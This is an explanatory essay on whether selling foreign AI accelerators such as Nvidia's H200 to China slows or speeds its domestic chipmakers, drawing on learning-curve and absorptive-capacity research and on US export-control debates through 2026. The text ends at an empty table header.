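# Does access to foreign AI accelerators speed or slow a rival's domestic chip industry?

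## The question and the rival answers

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, is by far the leading seller. Since October 2022 the United States has limited which accelerators its companies may sell to China, where Huawei and several smaller firms make their own. Much of the debate over those limits is about how the sales affect the Chinese chipmakers. Some people think imports take the market that Huawei needs to improve. Others think the local industry learns from imports, or that imports don't affect it and only add to China's compute, meaning its total AI computing power.

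American policy has swung between these views. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped shipping it in November 2026 without giving a reason. Any country that imports accelerators while trying to build its own faces the same question, but the debate is nearly always about China.

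### What goes into an accelerator

Hardly any company makes a whole accelerator. A company such as Nvidia or Huawei designs the circuits. A foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies have designed, then makes the processor die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. TSMC in Taiwan does this for Nvidia, and SMIC is the leading foundry in China. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the die hold the AI model and feed data to the die fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory, and CXMT in China is trying to join them. A packaging plant then joins the dies and memory into one unit. Nvidia's flagship of 2025, the B300, has two dies and eight memory stacks, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think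 tank.

Nvidia has spent nearly two decades developing CUDA, a software platform of prewritten code and tools for programming its chips. A company that has built its AI systems on CUDA can switch to another maker's accelerators, but switching takes time and engineering work.

"The domestic chip industry" covers several industries, and their interests sometimes differ. According to IFP, every Huawei accelerator that outsiders were known to have taken apart as of October 2025 contained dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire counts nearly three million such dies that TSMC made for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 despite US controls. Huawei's chips were Chinese designs, but for years the design may have been most of China's contribution to them.

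### Four kinds of foreign access

Nvidia's critics and defenders mostly argue about the sale of finished accelerators. A buyer who imports an H200 owns it and has less reason to order from Huawei. A country can also get foreign chip technology in three other ways, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same effect.

Chinese companies can rent foreign accelerators in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia, instead of importing them. Rented computing competes with Huawei much as an imported chip does, and it keeps developers on CUDA. But Beijing can't stop it at customs, and nobody in China can take the hardware apart. Washington can also cut off access to rented chips in a way that it can't with chips a company owns, and it has begun to do so. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes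 a US rule in force since 19 November 2026. The rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". At IFP's figure of about 15,800 units for an Nvidia H100, the threshold is roughly 760 chips, which is small for a data centre.

A Chinese chip designer could have its chips made at a foreign foundry, but US controls forbid this for advanced AI chips. The November rule tightened the checks on foundries and packagers. Allowing foreign production would help Chinese designers but hurt Chinese foundries. Huawei would get better dies than SMIC can make, so it would have more to sell and more users writing software for its chips. SMIC would lose the orders and the manufacturing experience that comes with them.

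Chinese factories can also buy foreign chipmaking equipment and memory. Both are inputs to domestic accelerators, so importing them raises Chinese accelerator output, even if it takes business from Chinese toolmakers and the memory maker CXMT. Someone can therefore consistently support selling accelerators to China while opposing sales of the equipment to make them. Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn proposed roughly this policy in 2020.

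### Faster or slower than what?

Imports speed up a domestic industry if it reaches a given level of output or chip quality earlier than it would have without them, and slow it if it gets there later. Most evidence in the public debate instead compares the industry before and after a change in access. Huawei had a record year after Nvidia lost its Chinese market, as Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and longtime chief executive, often points out. But demand for accelerators grew rapidly everywhere in those years, and Beijing was preparing incentives worth up to $70 billion for favored domestic companies, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. Some of Huawei's growth would have happened with Nvidia still in the market, but its accounts can't show how much.

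The answer also depends on what one measures. Huang usually cites market share. In May 2025 he put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 50%, down from nearly 95% four years earlier, as Vaid reported in *US export curbs on AI chips to China 'a failure'* (2025). By October he was saying it had gone from 95% to zero, according to Fortune (2025). These figures measure Nvidia's loss well but are a poor guide to Huawei's strength. Suppose Chinese factories can build at most one million accelerators a year and Chinese buyers want four million. If buyers import the other three million, the domestic share is 25%. Banning imports raises it to 100%, even though Chinese factories make no more chips than before.

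Quantity and quality also need to be considered separately. McGuire measures each maker's output as the number of chips times the performance of each, which is the right way to measure compute but can hide what is happening to an industry. A maker might double its volume with a design that has stopped improving, and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, found that Huawei's Ascend 910C did only about 60% of the work of an H100. The useful measure for the dispute over imports is displacement, the number of domestic accelerators that go unsold for each one imported. If displacement is near one, after adjusting for quality, imports add little compute and hurt local makers badly. If it is near zero, imports add compute without hurting local makers.

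### "It accelerated their chip industry"

Huang has argued more often than anyone that sales slow the rival. Export controls, he said in May 2025, gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that forcing Nvidia out "accelerated their chip industry" and pushed Chinese AI developers onto Chinese designs. In his view, protection lets Huawei earn revenue and build scale, and developers tend to stay with the platform they know. He says that half the world's AI developers are in China and that people switch computing platforms much less readily than they switch cars. If Chinese open models come to run best on Huawei's chips, he expects buyers in the Middle East and Africa to choose those chips too.

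Patel challenged Huang for seeming to claim both that Nvidia's chips were good enough to beat Huawei and that China would manage just as well without them. Huang answered that without a better option "you'll take the only choice you have". That is a fair account of what buyers do, but it leaves open whether Huawei can fill the orders, and his critics focus on that question.

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes the same argument based on investment. A shortage caused by US export restrictions enlarges the market open to Huawei, so Huawei invests more in serving it. The commentary recommends selling China capable chips, but not the best ones.

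Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the talks who said that, before approving the H200, White House officials considered options ranging from selling China nothing to flooding it with everything to overwhelm Huawei. Trump reportedly approved the sale for a different reason: Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance, so the sale risked little. That reason weakens the case for flooding the market, because the closer Huawei is to matching the H200, the fewer sales it would lose to a flood of H200s.

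The older version of the strategy is more careful. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, argued that China could succeed in advanced chipmaking only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling it manufacturing equipment. Without it, they wrote, China would find it nearly impossible to develop or maintain advanced factories for the foreseeable future. In their summary, they called for China "to remain reliant on democracies for state-of-the-art chips", with controls aimed at particular users and uses. The equipment ban would hold China's chipmaking back, while chip sales would keep China as a customer. People who cite the idea in favour of selling H200s often leave out the equipment ban.

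### Do sales teach the rival?

Few people in the policy debate say outright that selling accelerators to China makes Chinese chip makers better. The clearest statement comes from the Taipei newsletter Culpium, whose *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China* first builds the best case for selling, in which Nvidia takes the revenue that Huawei would have spent on research and factories, and then rejects it. Nvidia advertises that its chips help to design and make chips. Its cuLitho software speeds up computational lithography, the heavy calculation behind the patterns that a foundry prints on silicon. The newsletter concludes that Chinese firms "can and will use" such tools to replace Nvidia. This effect is real but limited, because faster calculation does not give SMIC the lithography machines that it cannot buy.

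Others imply that imports help by supporting the AI companies that will later buy Chinese chips. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* calls Nvidia's chips a "gateway drug". Anthropic and Google DeepMind both started on Nvidia hardware and later moved much of their work to other chips, and Chinese labs, under political pressure to leave, could do the same. These examples show only that Nvidia's customers can switch. McGuire mentions in passing how imports could help the chipmakers themselves. With enough H200s at home, he writes, China could spare some of its own accelerators for export to data centres abroad. Huawei would then gain foreign customers that it has too few chips to serve today. None of these writers measures the effect, and the claim is mostly a by-product of arguments about other things.

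### Do sales change much at all?

IFP and McGuire oppose the sales, but they think the sales would barely affect Huawei. IFP was writing about the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's best 2025 chip, and gave two reasons, either of which would be enough on its own. First, export controls on equipment and memory keep Chinese companies from making accelerators at scale, so imports mostly meet demand that no Chinese firm could have met. Second, Beijing would create what IFP calls "artificial demand" for Chinese chips, for instance by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure, so Huawei would sell its output anyway.

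McGuire's figures illustrate the supply argument. Even on assumptions he considers very aggressive, Huawei would produce about 5% of Nvidia's aggregate computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027. If Huawei's chip production rose a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half of Nvidia's computing power. Three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could produce domestically in a year until 2028 or 2029. McGuire sees Huawei's position as "evidence that the controls are working".

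Both forecasts assume that Chinese production would be the same with or without the American chips. In IFP's scenarios, approving B30A exports shrinks America's lead in new compute from 31-fold, under a watertight ban, to between fourfold and 1.7-fold, with Chinese output unchanged. That assumption is sensible for a single year in which factories are full, but much weaker for 2030, because Brookings's argument is about the factories and designs that companies decide to pay for now. IFP and McGuire can answer that argument only if the equipment controls hold, so that extra Chinese money buys few extra chips.

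McGuire and IFP also misjudged Beijing. McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win better ones, and IFP expected Beijing's restrictions to be short-lived or to narrow if it cared about keeping up in AI. Washington then approved the far better H200. AsiaOne reported that by November 2026 about 600,000 of them were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

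### Beijing's choice

Those stranded chips are the best evidence for the view that Washington no longer decides the matter. White House adviser David Sacks had backed the H200 approval as a way to bring competition to Huawei's home market. Four days after Trump announced it, Sacks said "They're rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

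Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) offers four explanations for why Beijing might hold back from buying Nvidia's H200 chips. Beijing may accept weaker AI models for some years in exchange for a strong chip industry, just as it kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments while its own network, UnionPay, developed. Mastercard processed its first domestic transaction in China only in 2024. Chinese officials also saw Washington ban the H20 in April 2025, after companies had built on it, and expect a similar ban on the H200. Chinese firms can manage with domestic chips, as DeepSeek did by optimising its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend. Finally, Beijing may care more about spreading good-enough AI through the economy than about having the best model. The commentary also quotes the analyst Paul Triolo's warning that large H200 purchases "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives".

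If Beijing reasons as Triolo does, it refuses imported accelerators because it agrees with Huang that they slow China's domestic chip industry. That belief is some evidence for Huang's claim, since Chinese officials know their own factories better than outsiders do. But it isn't proof, and fear of another cut-off would also lead Beijing to refuse imports.

The commentary's June verdict of "exactly zero market share" has turned out to be too strong. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, and several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each. But a sale needs both governments to agree, and at the end of 2026 neither seems keen. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, saying on 3 December 2026 of advanced chips going to China that "that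 door must be slammed shut".

### What would tell the answers apart

Unsold domestic chips would be the most direct sign of crowding out. If Huawei and its smaller rivals cut prices or accumulate stock when H200s arrive, imports are taking their market. If they sell everything they can build regardless of import levels, imports displace almost none of their sales that year. State-guaranteed demand makes this test less reliable because companies ordered to buy Huawei's Ascend chips will do so whatever they prefer. Purchases by companies free to choose are therefore better evidence.

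The timing of changes in output is a second check. If output climbs after new equipment or a memory shipment arrives but hardly moves when Washington bans or approves an Nvidia chip, that suggests supply is the limit. If Huang is right over the longer run, firms sheltered by a ban should increase their research budgets and factory orders more than comparable Chinese chip firms that it did not shelter. That increase may take years to produce more chips, so there could be zero displacement in 2026 and a large effect in 2030.

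If imported accelerators teach China's chip industry, their influence should be visible in Chinese chip design and lithography work, or the AI companies with the most Nvidia experience should become Huawei's most useful customers. DeepSeek's move to Huawei's Ascend chips fits that pattern. It also fits Huang's argument that export controls push Chinese companies toward domestic chips, since DeepSeek moved after Washington had restricted Nvidia's sales.

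The answer that Beijing decides is the easiest to check, because if it is right, imports should follow Chinese permissions more closely than American licences. H200 imports have followed this pattern so far. If that continues, a change in American sales rules will not help or hurt Huawei much, and managing the effect of imports on domestic chipmakers will fall mainly to the officials in Beijing who set the quota.

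## How imports could slow a domestic chip maker

When a Chinese internet company buys an Nvidia H200 instead of a Huawei Ascend, Huawei loses the revenue from that sale. The effects of crowding out, where imports reduce what domestic makers sell, earn or invest, may go well beyond that, because chipmakers get better at making chips largely by making them. A company that sells less this year therefore has higher costs next year, which reduces its sales further. Trump administration officials hope that H200 sales will hold Huawei back in this way, and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, notes that they are counting on Huawei losing feedback as well as revenue.

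### The learning curve

Learning by doing is the fall in a maker's unit cost as its total past output grows. In a chip factory it works mostly through yield, the share of chips that work. The factory pays about the same to process a wafer, the silicon disc that holds many chips, however many of them work. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90% of output can be faulty early in a chip's life, and that experience can bring this below 10%. Raising yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each good chip by almost 90%. Engineers raise yield largely by trial and error, adjusting temperature, timing and chemical mixtures from one run to the next.

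Economists usually write the learning curve as

c(Q) = c₁ × Q^(−b)

Here Q is the number of chips the maker has produced so far, c₁ is the cost of the first one, and b sets how steeply costs fall. Each doubling of Q multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the fraction by which unit cost falls per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to b of about 0.32.

Suppose a domestic maker has produced 1 million accelerators and its foreign rival 4 million. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by 20%, the rival's two extra doublings bring its unit cost to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the domestic maker's, so each chip costs the domestic maker about 1.56 times as much. This assumes both companies started from the same cost with the same machines, which isn't true of Huawei and Nvidia.

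Because a chip maker's costs fall with each doubling of its cumulative output, lost sales hurt a newcomer most. A maker that has produced 1 million chips and loses an order for another million misses a 20% cost reduction, while one that has produced 10 million and loses the same order misses about 3%. The experience stays with whoever runs the production line, so TSMC's engineers, not SMIC's, gained it from the dies TSMC made for Huawei.

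### Evidence from memory chips

Irwin and Klenow tested these ideas on DRAM, the chips that serve as a computer's working memory. They used average prices and the quarterly shipments of 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chip. They had no cost figures, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a model in which firms with larger shares charge larger markups. They estimated learning rates of 10% to 27% depending on the generation, with an average of 20%.

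Firms also learned from chips made by other firms, about 30% as much per chip as from their own, whether or not the other firm was in the same country. Since the rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, other firms' output added more in total to a firm's experience than its own did.

This narrows the cost gap in the example above. If each maker gets 0.3 of a chip's worth of experience from every chip the other makes, the domestic maker's effective experience rises from 1 million chips to 2.2 million, and its rival's from 4 million to 4.3 million. The domestic maker's cost is then about 1.24 times the rival's, down from 1.56. Each sale that moves from a domestic factory to a foreign one also reduces the domestic maker's experience by 0.7 of a chip, instead of a full chip.

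The finding that most weakens the crowding-out argument is that experience with one generation of DRAM mattered for the next in only two of the seven generations. Seven firms entered the market with the 64K generation without having made the previous one, while five experienced firms left. Irwin and Klenow concluded that any gains from promoting the industry may be short-lived, because a generation lasts only three to five years. By the same reasoning, losses from neglecting it would be short-lived too. If accelerators are like DRAM in this respect, a maker that imports shut out of one generation can try again with the next, as long as it has the money to stay in business.

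Irwin and Klenow also studied what happened after a 1986 agreement with the United States led the Japanese government to press its chipmakers to cut output. They estimate that this raised Japanese producers' costs by roughly 25% for two generations of chip, which is consistent with the crowding-out argument. But they infer costs from prices, and firms that ship less can charge more, so we can't tell from this estimate whether Japanese factories became worse at making chips.

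The 20% figure may be a little high. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of the same industry, found less learning after accounting for firms making several products at once. It also found that learning is fastest early in a chip's life, so losing orders then harms a newcomer most.

### Simulating a closed market

A learning curve alone doesn't show whether protection can turn a weak industry into an exporter. Baldwin and Krugman studied this question in *Market Access and International Competition* (working paper 1986, published 1988) by simulating the market from 1978 to 1983 for the 16K memory chip, the first chip Japan exported on a large scale. American firms had about 88% of their home market and 72% of sales outside the US and Japan, but under 13% in Japan. Shipping costs hardly anything for goods so small and valuable, so Baldwin and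 Krugman concluded that something was keeping American chips out of Japan. They didn't try to settle how much was due to government policy and how much to Japanese firms preferring to buy from each other.

Their model has six American firms and three Japanese ones, with the firms in each country identical. Each firm decides at the start how much capacity to build, then runs it at full capacity until the next generation replaces the chip. Yield rises with the number of batches a firm has processed, so a firm with twice the capacity ends up with about 2.6 times as many working chips. They set the learning exponent at 0.28, which means costs fall about 18% with each doubling of cumulative output. The government report they took the number from gave 28% as the fall per doubling, so their learning curve is flatter than the report's. They then adjusted the model until it reproduced actual prices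 and market shares. To match the small American share in Japan, they had to add a barrier equivalent to a 26% tariff.

With the barrier removed, no Japanese firm enters the simulated market. Without a protected home market, Japanese firms make fewer chips, so their costs are higher and they sell less abroad, which cuts their output further until none can make a profit. The American firms' underlying cost advantage was only about 6% at equal output, but costs in the simulation fall so steeply with production experience that this was enough to keep out an industry that in reality became a major exporter.

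The policy still left Japan worse off. In the simulation, opening the market cuts the Japanese price from $1.47 to $1.37 and makes Japan better off overall, counting both buyers' savings and changes in makers' profits. American buyers also gain. A trade war in which each country blocks the other's chips raises prices in both countries, and more so in Japan.

The conclusion that protection hurt Japan follows partly from the model's assumptions. Baldwin and Krugman assumed that every firm earned zero profit in the real market, so protection could not bring Japan profits to offset the higher prices. They also modeled the 16K chip alone, leaving out any help it gave Japanese firms with later chips. Irwin and Klenow's results suggest that this omission may not matter much for DRAM.

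The conclusion that protection created the exporters depends on how strongly firms learn from their own output, and the model fits the real market badly on this point. If firms compete in the textbook way, learning this strong leaves room for only two profitable firms, but the market had nine sizeable ones. To fit nine, Baldwin and Krugman had to assume competition so weak that they found it hard to believe. They suggested that yields might improve partly with time, regardless of volume. A small maker would then be at less of a disadvantage, and their results would be "much less striking".

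### Foundries and foreign experience

Memory is a commodity, while foundries make processors to each customer's design. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) has the best estimates for foundries, based on 17,089 survey responses from chip companies without their own factories about what they paid foundries between 2004 and 2019. The estimated learning rate is 4.5% if each foundry learns only from its own output of the same technology, 12.4% if experience with one technology also helps with others at the same foundry, and 22.3% if foundries also learn from output in other countries.

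Chinese prices explain much of the difference. China's starting price for 90-nanometre chips was lower than Taiwan's and Japan's had been, but it then fell slowly. That would mean slow learning if Chinese foundries could learn only from themselves, but if they could learn from others, they started partway down the learning curve because Taiwan and Japan had gone first. An early government subsidy would produce the same pattern. Goldberg and colleagues can't rule that out, though they point out that foundries in other countries that started late also started at low prices.

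In the 2024 version, which used data only up to 2014, Goldberg and colleagues estimated the three rates at 3.4%, 4.7% and about 8%, and described learning by doing as smaller than people commonly believe. The revised estimate for foundries is similar to Irwin and Klenow's for memory makers, which is somewhat reassuring, but an estimate that nearly triples between two versions of a paper deserves caution.

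In the 2026 estimates, a foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer of its own as from a wafer of the same technology made abroad. It learns about 18% as much from its own wafer of a different technology as from one of the same technology. A foundry such as SMIC that loses accelerator orders would therefore keep learning from everything else it makes, though more slowly. But because experience carries over between technologies, unlike in DRAM, orders lost today may still matter several generations later.

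Foundries seem to give up some profit now to gain experience that lowers their later costs. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that Chinese foundries would have charged about 5% more, and Taiwanese ones about 9% more, if they had ignored the effect of current output on future costs. A foundry that expects imports to take its later orders has less reason to keep its prices low, so it might raise them before any foreign chips arrive.

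Goldberg and colleagues think foreign experience spreads through shared customers, equipment suppliers, licences and engineers who change jobs, and they note that firms can choose to cut a country off. A country in that position has to rely on experience from its own output, so each lost order sets it back more. American export controls therefore make crowding out a greater danger for SMIC than these averages suggest, though they also reduce the number of foreign chips that could cause it.

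### Full factories and guaranteed buyers

This argument assumes that a domestic chip maker produces one fewer chip for each sale it loses to imports. That was reasonable for the memory makers. Irwin and Klenow's method requires firms to have spare capacity, and they cite industry figures showing that chip factories ran at between 43% and 78% of capacity from 1978 to 1992. But a factory that is already full would have had to turn the customer away anyway, so losing the sale does not reduce its output.

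A simple formula covers both cases. Let K be the number of accelerators that domestic makers can produce in a year, D total demand, M imports, and G state-guaranteed demand, meaning the domestic chips that are certain to find buyers because the government requires or subsidises the purchase. Then

domestic sales = min(K, max(G, D − M))

In this formula, buyers take every import they can get and buy domestic chips only to meet their remaining demand, except for the domestic purchases that the government guarantees. This is about the most pessimistic assumption possible about domestic makers' appeal. All quantities are in chips of equal performance.

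Suppose domestic makers can build 1.0 million chips, the government guarantees sales of 0.6 million, and total demand is 3 million.

| Imports (million) | Demand left over (million) | Domestic sales (million) | Sales lost to imports (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The first 2 million imports displace no domestic chips, because they fill orders that domestic factories could not have filled. Each of the next 0.4 million displaces one domestic chip. Further imports displace none, because the government guarantees the sale of the remaining domestic chips. The loss therefore never exceeds K − G, here 0.4 million chips. If the government guarantees the sale of everything domestic factories can make, imports displace nothing.

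Even in the worst case, imports do limited damage through the learning curve. An industry that has made 1 million chips so far would reach 2.0 million after a year at full capacity, or 1.6 million after a year at the guaranteed minimum. At a 20% learning rate, the lower output would leave its unit cost about 7% higher. If imports held sales at the minimum for many years, the gap would approach 18%. That is a real handicap, but much smaller than the 56% in the earlier example, and some of it would disappear if the industry could learn from foreign output.

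People who doubt that the H200 will hurt Huawei are in effect placing China in the top rows of the table. *Why Nvidia's H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China's Huawei*, by Cao, cites analysts who think Chinese demand is large enough for both American and domestic chips. McGuire's figures for Huawei's output imply a small K, and IFP's "artificial demand" is G. Phillips-Robins adds that Beijing has signalled it will let foreign chips supply only what Chinese companies can't. If Beijing limits imports to that shortfall, D − K, domestic chip makers lose no sales to them.

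If domestic capacity grew to 2 million and nothing else in the table changed, only the first million imports would be harmless, and domestic makers could lose up to 1.4 million sales. This complicates Khan and Flynn's plan to sell chips while withholding chipmaking equipment, which Phillips-Robins also recommends to anyone who wants Nvidia to win Huawei's customers. If the equipment controls work, Chinese factories stay small and run at full capacity, so Nvidia can take few sales from them. Flooding the market would do most of its damage to Chinese chip makers if the controls failed and their factories grew.

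The formula also treats domestic makers as one company. If state orders go mainly to Huawei, the smaller firms have no guaranteed sales, and they are the ones that lose sales to imports.

### What scarcity pays for

The formula includes the number of chips but not their price. Suppose each domestic accelerator costs $10,000 to make. With 2 million imports in the market, domestic makers sell their 1 million chips at $15,000 each and make a profit of $5 billion. Without imports, buyers who want 3 million chips compete for 1 million, the price rises to $25,000, and domestic makers' profit rises to $15 billion. The imports displace no domestic chips, but they reduce the domestic industry's profit by $10 billion. These prices are invented, but imports should lower prices whenever they relieve a shortage.

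The effect of lost profits depends on how chipmakers would have spent the money. Another $10 billion adds little if the government already gives them all the finance they can use, and it adds little capacity if they can't buy the machines they need. Research spending can still help, because better designs and software get more computing out of the same number of dies, and a company can pay engineers for that work without importing equipment. So even under strict equipment controls, lower profits could slow the improvement of domestic chips.

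The profits also have to reach the companies that would invest them. In a shortage, the extra money tends to go to whoever controls the scarcest part. If that is high-bandwidth memory, the memory supplier can raise its price and take much of what the accelerator's designer would otherwise have gained. Government pressure to keep prices low would leave the money with the buyers. Domestic AI companies pay the $10 billion, get a third as many chips, and may have less to spend on domestic accelerators later.

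None of the three studies measures this channel. Baldwin and Krugman's comes closest, because firms in their model choose capacity based on the market they expect. In their free-trade simulation, no Japanese firm builds a factory, so American imports leave no Japanese chips unsold. Looking only for unsold stock would therefore miss the harm from imports.

The same thing can happen in the example with 3 million buyers. Imports of 2 million a year take no sales from domestic makers while they can build only 1 million chips. But if a maker built a second factory, bringing capacity to 2 million, it could still sell only 1 million chips with those imports. The second factory would stand idle, so a sensible company wouldn't build it, even with a guarantee of 0.6 million sales. It might build the factory if it expected demand to grow to 4 million by the time the factory opened, because the second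 million chips would then sell even with the imports. It might also build if the government promised to buy the output of factories that don't exist yet and the company believed the promise.

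## How imports could teach a domestic chip maker

The crowding-out argument leaves out anything domestic chip makers might learn from imports. Irwin and Klenow found that memory makers learned from each other's output, and Goldberg and colleagues found the same effect, though weaker, among foundries. Neither study explains why some companies learn more from their rivals than others do. The usual explanation is absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge, which depends on what it already knows.

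### Copying takes research

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, pointed out that a firm has to do research of its own before it can understand and copy anyone else's, so part of its research budget pays for the ability to learn. Economists had traditionally thought that leaks of knowledge between firms discourage research, because a firm has less reason to pay for a discovery that its rivals will copy.

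Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, restate the model compactly. In terms of what a firm knows, it is

z = x + β × γ(x, δ) × X

Here z is the firm's useful knowledge, and its unit costs fall as z rises. Its own research is x, and its rivals' research is X. The coefficient β, between 0 and 1, is how much a unit of rivals' research helps the firm, once understood, compared with a unit of its own. The firm's absorptive capacity, γ, is the share of rivals' research that it takes in. This share rises with x and falls with δ, the difficulty of the material. Cohen and Levinthal also include knowledge from universities and government laboratories, and the amount the firm takes in depends on γ in the same way.

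A simple formula for γ, equivalent to a version by Martin that Leahy and Neary describe, is γ = x / (x + d), where d is the amount of research a firm must do to absorb half of what is available. Harder material has a larger d. For example, suppose three companies buy the same foreign accelerator, and X is 100, β is 0.5 and d is 20.

| Own research (x) | Fraction absorbed (γ) | Knowledge gained from the import | Total knowledge (z) |
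|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 10 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 25 | 45 |

The accelerator more than doubles what the strongest company knows and is useless to the company that does no research.

Access to the accelerator also raises the return on research. If the strongest company does one more unit of research, it gains that unit plus about 0.6 of a unit from understanding the foreign chip better. Imports could therefore lead a domestic maker to spend more on research, contrary to the crowding-out argument. Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) provides some evidence for this from 1,719 business units of 318 American companies in the mid-1970s. In chemicals and in electrical equipment, which includes semiconductors, companies spent more on research in lines of business where rivals' knowledge leaked more easily. Cohen and Levinthal noted that this wasn't a direct test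 of their model.

Leahy and Neary object to the 1989 model's assumption that the harder the material is, the more a firm's own research helps it to learn. That can't be right at the extreme. If knowledge is impossible to absorb, no amount of research will help. This matters for chips because much of what a foundry knows can't be recovered from the chips it sells.

### Prior knowledge and effort

In their 1990 paper, Cohen and Levinthal mostly explain why prior knowledge matters so much for learning. They draw on psychology, including an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. They argue that companies also need prior knowledge to learn, and that they gain it from manufacturing as well as research. So a domestic chip maker that loses production to imports may also lose some of its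 ability to learn from them.

Absorptive capacity builds on itself. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may not notice when the field becomes worth re-entering, and by then catching up is more expensive. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout". Their example is Monsanto's exit from one branch of silicon manufacturing, which Robert Reich feared was irreversible. The newcomers to memory chips in Irwin and Klenow's study are a more encouraging example, though they may have done research in the field before entering it, which shipment data couldn't show.

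Kim (1998), in *Crisis Construction and Organizational Learning*, reduces absorptive capacity to two elements, existing knowledge and intensity of effort. Kim studied Hyundai Motor, which acquired foreign car technology, assimilated it and then improved on it. Hyundai's managers created crises to make their engineers work harder. Kim argues that these crises, unlike those from outside, present a clear gap in performance and move engineers from imitation towards innovation. Kim saw similar learning in other Korean industries, and Samsung's memory business is the case closest to accelerators.

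### Do countries catch up this way?

The main statistical test is by Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2000), in *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, a working paper that they published in 2004. They used data on 13 manufacturing industries in 12 mostly rich countries from 1970 to 1992. For each industry and year they found the country with the highest total factor productivity, meaning output relative to the labour and capital that went into it, and measured how far the others were behind. Their preferred estimate, leaving out fixed differences between industries and years, is

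productivity growth = 0.12 × leader's growth + 0.07 × gap + 0.42 × R&D + 1.02 × R&D × gap

R&D is research spending as a share of the industry's value added, and the gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's productivity divided by the country's. The last term is the absorptive capacity effect, which makes research more valuable to industries that have more to copy. Raising R&D by one percentage point of value added adds about 0.4 points a year to productivity growth in the leading country, about 0.8 points in a country 70% as productive as the leader, and about 1.1 points in a country half as productive.

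Imports did much less. Once Griffith and colleagues accounted for research and education, an extra 10 percentage points of imports from the leader, relative to value added, raised growth by about 0.2 points a year at 70% of the leader's productivity. The estimate was only weakly significant. Imports from anywhere in the world did about as well as imports from the leader, which would be odd if buyers were learning from the best products. Griffith and colleagues again found only a small effect of trade in the published version.

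Other researchers using similar data are less sure that R&D helps countries absorb foreign technology. Kneller (2002), in *Frontier Technology, Absorptive Capacity and Distance*, found that R&D raised productivity but did not help with absorption. *Absorptive Capacity and Frontier Technology* (2002) also reports weaker evidence for R&D than for human capital, the education and skills of the workforce. Education mattered in all of these studies, so building an engineering workforce may be a safer choice than spending on R&D.

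This evidence applies only loosely to Huawei. The data end in 1992 and cover no developing country, and only France, Germany, Italy and the United States reported electrical goods as a separate industry. The import figures also combine competing products with parts and materials, so they can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of lost sales.

Griffith and colleagues estimate the largest gains for the industries furthest behind. But Leahy and Neary cite work by Blomström and Kokko finding that local firms learned most from foreign-owned ones when the gap between them was smallest. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, think both effects occur. A laggard has more to copy, but one with too little absorptive capacity may gain nothing from new foreign knowledge and have no reason to invest in understanding it. China probably has more than enough absorptive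 capacity in chip design, but this is less clear for the most advanced manufacturing.

### What engineers can learn from an accelerator

A company that buys an H200 gets the chip but not its design plans. Technology is hard to transfer even between allies who share plans, which Griffith and colleagues illustrate with an example from the economist Kenneth Arrow. During the Second World War, the British gave the Americans plans for a jet engine, and the Americans needed ten months to redraw them to suit their own practice.

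| Route | What a domestic maker can learn | What it can't learn this way | Imports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
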